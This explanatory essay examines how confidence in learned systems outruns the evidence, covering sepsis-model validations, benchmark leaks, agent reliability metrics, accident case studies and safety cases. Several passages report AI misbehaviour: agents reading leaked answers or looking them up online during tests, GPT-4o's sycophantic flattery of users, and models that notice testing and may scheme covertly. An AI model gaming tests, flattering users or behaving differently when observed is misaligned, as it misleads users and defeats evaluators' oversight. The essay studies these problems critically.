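Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a widely used model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. One of its predictors was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order is a good sign that a sepsis diagnosis will follow, but it is useless as a warning to the doctor who has just placed it.

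Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked the model's scores in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About one in eight alerts was correct. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

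In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains why Epic's accuracy figure was higher than the Michigan team's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one the US government uses to judge hospitals, and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. Both figures can therefore be correct. Epic had measured how well the scores matched what doctors noticed, but hospitals wanted to know about patients doctors had not noticed yet.

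Michigan's result was typical. According to TechTarget, a review by researchers at Northwell Health found that the Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC averaged 0.65 in outside validations, with individual results for the first version ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different type of model, built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned its own copy. The new version beat the old one everywhere, but the results varied a good deal:

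| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's range was roughly right overall, but only one of the four systems fell within it. Wong and colleagues think the model does better where more patients arrive with sepsis already developing, and worse at specialist centres whose patients have more complicated illnesses. The thresholds differ so much that a hospital using another's threshold could miss many more cases than expected or give its staff too many alerts to handle.

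The last column concerns patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before the laboratory had returned a blood count. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients, and the study excluded them. Counting them as misses lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%. No model could have given many of them much warning, so it is debatable whether to count them. But a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of its sepsis cases should know that the figure excludes these patients.

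Even at a single institution, the result depends on how testers define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same scores from 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Boston. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. Under the research definition, it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before a doctor's first order for a lactic acid test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. When Wong and colleagues restricted the scores in a similar way at their four systems, the AUROC fell by at most 0.03, so it is unclear how much the second version still depends on doctors' suspicions.

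Testers also have to decide whether to count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both at the Tufts hospitals near Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Judging each hospitalization by its highest relevant score gave an AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often temporarily mute further alerts after the first, and when the researchers simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. The Tufts hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, and Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour window with a tuned copy, so 0.62 is probably too low for many hospitals. But the 0.86 and 0.62 results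 came from the same model and the same group of patients.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training searches for parameter settings that fit the examples, and usually many settings do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on tests but behave differently in use.

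"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" illustrates the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people whom one infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, a growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.25 with D = 20. A forecaster who tests both versions against early data will find them equally accurate. But the first version predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 48%.

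The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting values. Their scores were almost equal on the ordinary test but diverged on distorted photographs and, in one medical application, on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. An earlier experiment by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an even larger difference. They trained 100 copies of a Google language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

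A developer cannot tell from a test score which of the many possible models the training has produced. Extra tests under altered conditions can help distinguish them, but only for alterations that someone thinks of. The developer also has to repeat these tests after each retraining, even if the main test score has not changed.

### Leaked answers

A good test score is weak evidence of ability if the system had access to the answers. Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes public tests and their solutions. A model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, and it will do worse on new questions of the same difficulty. In *New Paper*, a blog post on their study of AI agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that such leaks may have made progress in capability look faster than it is.

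Answers can leak during a test as well. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results of that study, lists three leaks that the researchers found in their own testing software. The file with each question also contained the answer, and the agent could open it. The names of other folders revealed which public test the agent was taking. In many cases, an agent looked up the answers on a website that had a copy of the test. The researchers closed all three routes and blocked the best-known copies, but it is hard to prevent every leak in a test that requires web browsing.

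### The same task, run again

One test does not establish what an agent will do every time in a given situation, but the figure of 1.07 billion tests was calculated as if it did. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task and found that the agents often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. The researchers had switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words wherever the provider allowed it. Some variation remained, partly because a server's workload changes the order in which it does arithmetic, which affects rounding.

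The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

They divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, and measure these with twelve metrics:

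| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Actions, by type | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| | Actions, by order | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail 20% of the time, divided by normal accuracy |
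| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy on five paraphrases of each instruction, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
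| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The confidence figures come from asking the agent, after each task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model judges whether the agent broke a rule and how serious the violation was.

If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric measures repeatability, not skill. The first public version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so older accounts of the study quote consistency scores of 30% to 75%, while the corrected range is 55% to 87%. Because five runs are few, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each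 run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent can still break rules and get a high safety score. One agent in the tracker scored 0.97 for safety, although it broke a rule in 6% of its tasks.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steeply but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Most agents now cope well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many still do worse when an instruction is reworded. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent agents estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but their confidence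 on individual tasks may still not separate successes from failures. The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on 80% of tasks, but its discrimination is 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so its confidence ratings would give a user little help in deciding which results to check.

The overall score depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of it. An agent that always claimed 90% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.35 if it succeeded on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%, even if it were no better at recognising its failures. The overall score rises from 0.69 for the least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7%, to 0.85 for the most accurate, and almost four-fifths of that rise comes from the Brier score. Consistency and robustness each rise by only 0.05. The small rise in consistency supports the researchers' conclusion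 more strongly than their headline figure does, but robustness was already at 0.92 and had little room to rise.

Agents with equal accuracy can also differ in ways that matter to users. Two agents in the tracker succeed on about 50% of tasks, but one scores 0.55 for outcome consistency and keeps 96% of its accuracy when the wording changes, while the other scores 0.67 and keeps 87%.

Rabanser and colleagues have published doubts about their own work. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. A very accurate agent might not need a separate measure of reliability, but they think this would require an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Reliability may also be improving fast even if it is improving slowly relative to accuracy. They calculated from their earlier results that a straight-line trend would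 reach perfect reliability within three years, but they do not expect the trend to be straight because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general, and 26 tasks is a small number. The study also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) per benchmark, and a different one might change the results. In late November 2026, the tracker's newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or the later Claude Mythos 5.2, so the pattern may not hold for the latest systems.

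Recent models often consider that they may be being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

### What formal proof can add

Formal verification checks a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. An engineer specifies a property, and a program either proves that it holds for every input in the range or looks for an input that violates it. For example, suppose a single unit of a neural network computes max(0, 2x − y) and triggers an alarm when the result is above 0.4. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must be between 0.5 and 1.1, so every input in that range triggers the alarm. Testing could not establish this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

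A verifier can analyze a whole network by carrying ranges of possible values from one layer to the next. These ranges tend to become looser with each layer, so the verifier may fail to prove something that is true. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases according to which units are switched on, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) made exact verification work for experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. They proved, for example, that the networks they checked never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

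They could state this rule because the inputs are physical quantities. Nobody knows how to write "the casting has a crack" as a condition on pixel values, so proofs about image classifiers usually establish something narrower, for example that brightening one particular photograph by up to 5% will not change the verdict. Such a proof can hold even if the verdict is wrong.

A proof about the aircraft networks also does not establish that the five readings are accurate. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, a network can behave exactly as Katz and colleagues proved it would and still steer the aircraft into a collision.

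## How developers and testers become surer than their evidence allows

Developers sometimes believe more about a learned system than their tests support. Incomplete test coverage limits what they can know, but it does not explain this overconfidence. Much of the research on it comes from older industries, where accident investigators have recorded in detail what engineers checked and concluded.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for an activity that gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. By their definition, it occurs when someone carries out a specific safety activity at a particular time, someone intends or believes that the activity will provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs about safety stay the same afterwards. The relevant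 beliefs are those of the people who make decisions about the design or its operation, who are often not the people who ran the test.

Rae and Alexander studied four accidents, using at least one official report on each, and listed the safety activities that the documents mention. They excluded activities that never took place, that changed beliefs without leading to effective action, that nobody expected to provide information, or that had no link to the accident's causes. They classed the rest as probatively blind, then labelled and grouped the passages about them to find out how and why each had failed.

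### Four accidents

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787 airliners, one on the ground in Boston and one in flight. The battery's maker, GS Yuasa, had driven a nail through a cell in 2006 to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this one documented test that a fire would not spread to other cells. It also scanned every battery for defects, but the resolution was too low to show them. The safety assessment estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours; both failures occurred within the first 52,000 flight hours.

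The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. That day the crew had tested the cement seal in the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe and watching for a rise, which would mean fluid was leaking in. The pressure rose repeatedly, but the crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which the surrounding fluid squeezed the pipe. They ran the test again on a smaller pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and accepted that result although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

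The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Before the previous mission, a NASA report had put the probability that no foam would come off that part of the tank at 99%. The calculation left out several known cases of foam loss and assumed that no foam had come off on flights without a record. Investigators later put the chance of foam loss at 10%. During Columbia's last flight, engineers used a computer model that predicted dangerous damage, but they believed that it overestimated the damage, which they judged acceptable. They were still uneasy, but managers heard little about their uncertainty.

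The fourth case is an Australian government scheme to insulate homes, in which four young installers died in 2009 and 2010. Industry representatives had told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving the same kind of foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops, but the resulting risk register left out training and workplace safety.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness:

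- a strong prior belief that the system is safe
- a shift of purpose from safety to compliance with rules
- a view of success as finding no problems
- a desire for certainty and closure
- too little skill or information to do the analysis well
- separation between safety staff and the people who design or run the system
- difficulty in responding to any problem that the analysis finds

Rae and Alexander call these cautious hypotheses. Investigators know the outcome and witnesses revise their memories, so Rae and Alexander inferred people's beliefs from their actions. To do so, they had to assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, which excludes the possibility that some knowingly took a risk. They also accepted the causal claims in the official reports. They studied only accidents, although they think the same conditions exist in many organisations that work with dangerous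 systems. If so, those conditions are not enough to cause an accident, and only a comparison with projects that ended well could show how much they matter.

### How much a pass should change a belief

Taken literally, the third element of the definition also covers good tests, since a careful inspection of a sound bridge changes no one's opinion. This matters little in a study of accidents, where there was always something to find. Before an accident, one should ask whether a test would have failed if the system had been bad.

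Suppose a developer is 70% sure that a system is reliable. A reliable system passes a certain test 99% of the time, and an unreliable one passes it 95% of the time. The ratio of these two chances is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if reliable) / P(pass if unreliable)

Here the ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. The odds rise from 7 to 3 to about 7.3 to 3, so a belief of 70% becomes about 71%. Ten independent passes bring it to about 78%. The increase is small because even an unreliable system would pass all ten tests 60% of the time.

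Harder tests are worth far more:

| Chance that an unreliable system passes | Belief after one pass | Belief after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 32% |
| 60% | 79% | 6% |
| 20% | 92% | 3% |

All three rows start from 70% confidence and assume that a reliable system passes 99% of the time. One pass on the hardest test raises confidence as much as 39 passes on the easiest. Even on the easiest test, a single failure should more than halve the developer's confidence.

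Testers can estimate how often a bad system passes by testing one they know is bad, though nobody knows these pass rates exactly and real systems do not divide neatly into reliable and unreliable ones. GS Yuasa could have scanned a battery with a deliberate wrinkle in its windings. At the resolution it used, a wrinkled battery looked like a sound one, so the likelihood ratio for that defect was 1 and no number of scans could have justified more confidence that a battery was free of it. Developers of a learned system can run their tests on an older version with a known fault, or on a copy they have damaged on purpose.

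### Sources of excess confidence

Repeating a test until the system passes can make a good test nearly worthless. Suppose a tester allows up to ten independent attempts at the hardest test in the table and reports only the first pass. An unreliable system would then pass 89% of the time, and a pass would raise a 70% belief that the system is reliable to 72% instead of 92%. Rae and Alexander call this practice "double dipping". Three laboratory tests of Deepwater Horizon's cement showed that the mixture was unstable, and each time staff blamed the test. Machine-learning developers can make the same mistake by trying several test sets or definitions of success and reporting only the best score.

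People also examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, as Ditto and Lopez found in 1992. Managers in the shuttle programme asked engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous, when a safety review would normally require proof that it was not. Checking a surprising failure is sensible, because tests do go wrong, but a team that checks only failures will correct the test errors that make a system look worse and keep those that make it look better.

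Pressure to release a product makes this worse, because a problem found late is expensive to correct. Officials in the Australian scheme treated its start date as fixed. At Boeing, reopening the battery analysis would have meant challenging a certification plan that the US Federal Aviation Administration had already approved.

A large amount of testing can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Thales, which designed the 787's battery system, relied on GS Yuasa's conclusions, Boeing reviewed Thales's work, and the aviation authority reviewed Boeing's. The four organisations appeared to agree, but their conclusions about the spread of fire all relied on the same nail-penetration test. GS Yuasa also had over 14,000 similar cells in service without such a failure. Even if each cell had run for ten years, the rule of three would only support a failure rate below about one in 400 million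 hours per cell, a limit 25 times higher than the rate in the assessment.

### What practitioners do

Teams that build products on language models often have no established test. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026) interviewed 19 people working on such products in fields including healthcare, law and education. The interviewees' methods ranged from formal evaluation to "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right. Some teams collected plenty of results but could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions to the model, the documents it had retrieved or the model itself.

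Van der Maden and colleagues also summarise two earlier surveys. Nahar and colleagues found that teams at Microsoft spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing, and that 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc. In a mostly academic sample from before the spread of large language models, Zhou and colleagues found that 54% believed in using as many metrics as possible, despite knowing the metrics' limitations. Using many metrics is reasonable if each can detect a different fault, but if they all reward the same thing, the extra ones increase confidence while adding almost no information.

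Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies and whose quality is hard to define. A person can notice a fault that nobody has thought of measuring. But an informal check has no fixed standard for failure, so a tester who expects the product to work can easily excuse a bad answer.

Practitioners may also take it as a good sign when users rarely complain. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven people affected by such systems' decisions. One practitioner said that trust was probably intact as long as people used the system and rarely complained. Another pointed out that users may follow a system's recommendations because they have no alternative. Such users might not complain about a bad system either, so few complaints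 are weak evidence that users trust a system and even weaker evidence that it is reliable.

In interviews by Vereschak and colleagues, three practitioners considered openness about their working methods important for trust, while none of the people affected by decisions mentioned it. Such interviews show what developers treat as evidence, but they cannot measure how far their confidence exceeds their systems' factual reliability.

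### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company overrode its own testers' doubts about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

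Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, together with safety evaluations that dealt mostly with malicious use. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The standard test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Expert testers also talked with the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but had no test for it in its launch process.

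OpenAI weighed the positive results against the testers' subjective doubts and launched the update. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poor evidence of whether the update was sycophantic, because users may prefer a model that agrees with them. A sycophantic update could therefore do as well as a sound one, or better, which would make the likelihood ratio 1 or less. Training had also used the same kind of rating as a reward, so the test partly measured whether training had raised those ratings. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

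It is hard to judge how strong a warning the testers' unease was at the time, even though it looks clear in hindsight, because OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. A company that held back every update that felt slightly off might release very few.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and poor reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its standard tests and A/B experiments, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish each update's known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments a week after the launch and did not specify how much doubt should be enough to stop one.

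### Safety cases and Leveson's objection

Engineers in several industries have to write out the reasoning that leads from their evidence to their confidence. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An assurance case is the same kind of argument about any property, including reliability. Developers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

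A case for the casting inspection aid might begin with the claim that at least 90% of its verdicts at the first factory are right, supported by its test score of 94.3%. For the score to support the claim, the developers also have to claim that the test photographs resemble the factory's production, and a reviewer can ask how they know. If the developers counted one week's castings, they would find that unusual ones are more common there than in the test. Correcting for this would lower the estimate to 91.5%, which still supports the claim, but the developers would also see that the 90% claim fails at the second site.

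Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that arguments for a system's safety encourage the bias they should correct. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she maintains that people can always argue that something is safe, whether or not it is. People who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret what they find accordingly.

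Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case had missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it already believed the Nimrod was safe when they began. Leveson reads the review as blaming the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. But Haddon-Cave recommended renaming them "risk cases", which suggests that he wanted to reform them.

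In a mailing-list post headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argued instead for requiring developers to follow a specific process, which avoids confirmation bias because nobody selects which evidence to present. The accidents above count against this argument. The 787's batteries had passed a prescribed certification process. On Deepwater Horizon, managers followed a standard decision tree and so sent home a team that could have run another test of the cement.

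Leveson's own method of analysis is a better answer, because analysts start by asking how a system could cause harm. She reports that when analysts applied it to a US missile defence system, they found so many ways it could launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. The analysis changed beliefs, although the report of its success comes from the method's inventor.

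Peter Wilkinson, a former British regulator who helped develop safety cases for offshore oil and gas, replied that confirmation bias is the reason to have a regulator rigorously challenge each case. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he adds that prescriptive rules have the same problem, because they assume that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also disputes Leveson's statement that accident rates were much higher in some industries that had adopted safety cases, saying he found no source for it. On the mailing list, a participant in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors. Hobbs (2015), however, argues in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

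Neither side has much evidence about whether safety cases work. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for the British safety regulator, which dealt with perceived benefits but found good support for the view that offshore safety cases had helped companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor and the worry about confirmation bias credible. Their admission carries some weight because all three work on safety cases themselves.

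### Looking for counter-evidence

Some engineers now make the search for faults part of the argument. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, such as "the factory makes more unusual castings than the test set contains". *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Bloomfield and Rushby, calls for a systematic search for defeaters throughout development, because outside reviewers usually arrive late and only occasionally. It also proposes writing a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false.

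The same framework uses confirmation measures to judge how strongly evidence supports a claim. One well-known measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To calculate it, developers have to estimate how probable the evidence would be if their claim were false, which they never have to do when they only look for support.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners recruited through their own professional contacts. All 19 used reviews, but only five described reviewers who examined each step of the reasoning. Twelve had used defeaters. One of them said their organisation had written safety cases for several releases before trying defeaters, which then revealed about 25 problems nobody had seen, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but the result changed the team's view of its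 own product, which a probatively blind activity does not do.

Defeaters can also inflate confidence. One proposed score counts how many defeaters a team has resolved, but a team can score 12 out of 12 by listing only easy ones. Some practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that an ordinary claim can often be reworded as a defeater, which makes a case look more thoroughly challenged than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording why each defeater matters, what it assumes and how severe it is, especially when the team dismisses it.

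Researchers have also tried to calculate a single probability that a case's main claim is true. In a 2016 report for NASA, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of such methods, with little success, and found some of the results implausible. Only two of the 19 practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study had used such a method on a real system, and 13 disliked the idea. Some said that an unfounded number is worse than none, because people outside the field will trust it.

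Independent testers are the simplest safeguard against overconfidence. Researchers at the University of Michigan, who had no product to defend, found the Epic sepsis model far less accurate than its maker had reported. But testers need new evidence to be independent. The authorities who reviewed the 787 assessment belonged to a separate organisation but read the same documents.

### Arguments for frontier models

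Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have borrowed the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published outlines of safety cases. One is for an argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and another is for an argument that control measures would contain a model that tried to cause harm. Companies also publish system cards, in which they describe a model's risks, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added.

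Feakins and colleagues object that these arguments mostly begin after development. In effect, the developer calls the model safe because its tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, they argue, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. They want developers to record hazards and decisions from before training until the model is retired, including choices about what to leave out of the training data. Otherwise a safety case may become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. They also mention that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases because he thinks they harm developers' reasoning, and that he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

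Records of careful development would help reviewers find neglected hazards. But the comparison with engines is limited, because an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, while developers of a learned system depend heavily on tests to find out how it behaves.

This makes it especially important to know what a bad model would do in those tests. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. They treat this as an argument that the developer has reduced a risk and may accept what remains. But recent models often consider that they may be in a test. If training mainly taught a model to behave well when it considers this, the measured rate could fall just as far while its behaviour in use improved much less.

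## How operators estimate reliability from experience

Operators rarely have a test set. They first judge a system by its appearance and by what others claim about it, then revise that judgment as they see its outputs. Psychologists study this revision by giving people an automated aid and asking how often they think it is right. Most of these aids are not learned systems, because the experimenter decides in advance which answers will be wrong, but this makes little difference to the person using the aid.

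### The ship-classification experiments

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify ships with an automated aid whose reliability changed without warning. Each ship appeared as a small white circle on a sea chart. Participants applied a set of rules to classify it as one of six types, such as a cargo vessel, and rated their confidence. The aid then recommended a type, which they could accept or reject. Finally, the screen showed the correct answer, and participants used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

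Most earlier studies had asked for an estimate only after a block of many cases. Asking after every ship lets researchers see what a single error does. The team ran three experiments of this kind, the first of which it published separately:

| Experiment | Condition | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| First | High | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| | Low | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
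| Second | Start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 ships each |
| | Start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 ships each |
| | Constant | 75% for 160 ships |
| Third | Large drop | 90% for 40 ships, 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| | Medium drop | The same, with a drop to 50% |
| | Small drop | The same, with a drop to 70% |

Average estimates moved towards the true figure, but they lagged behind each change and never fully caught up. Participants also underestimated good aids at first. In a model the team later fitted to the answers, the average starting estimate was between 74% and 84% for aids that began at 90% or 95%. Participants started too low even in the third experiment, where the experimenters had told them that the aid's past record was 90%. But those who began with a 55% aid overestimated it, starting at about 67%, so participants were not simply pessimistic. The slider returned to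 50% before every answer, which may have pulled high estimates down.

Estimates of the aid's reliability were much higher just after it had been right than just after it had been wrong, even though one more result adds very little evidence after a hundred uses.

A spell of poor performance also lowered estimates after the aid had recovered, which may have been reasonable. In the large-drop condition, the aid was right on 36 of the first 40 ships, 12 of the next 40 and 72 of the last 80. A participant who counted every ship equally would estimate its reliability at 75% (120 of 160), although it was now right 90% of the time. Whether 75% or 90% is the better forecast depends on how likely another bad spell is, which participants could not know.

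### Models of the changing estimate

The team later compared eight models of how people arrive at such estimates, using the answers of 240 participants. (It had excluded another 20 who seemed not to be taking the rating task seriously.)

One model treats the operator like a tester who assumes that the system never changes. It represents the operator's belief by a beta distribution, the same kind that testers use for pass-or-fail results. If p and q describe the belief at the outset, the estimate after some experience is

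r = (p + number right) / (p + q + number of cases)

With p = 9 and q = 1, the operator's estimate starts at 90%, and a single error lowers it to 9/11, or 82%. After 100 cases, 90 of them right, one more error lowers it only from 90% to 89%. Each new case counts for less than the one before it, so this model cannot produce the strong effect of recent outcomes that appeared in the experiments.

The delta rule gives new cases a constant influence. The operator compares the latest outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, with the current estimate and moves part of the way towards it:

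r(t) = r(t−1) + a(outcome − r(t−1))

The learning rate a sets how far each new outcome moves the estimate. Over many cases, the estimate is a weighted average of past outcomes, in which the outcome i cases ago has weight a(1 − a)ⁱ. The last five outcomes account for 88% of the weight at a learning rate of 0.35 and 14% at a rate of 0.03.

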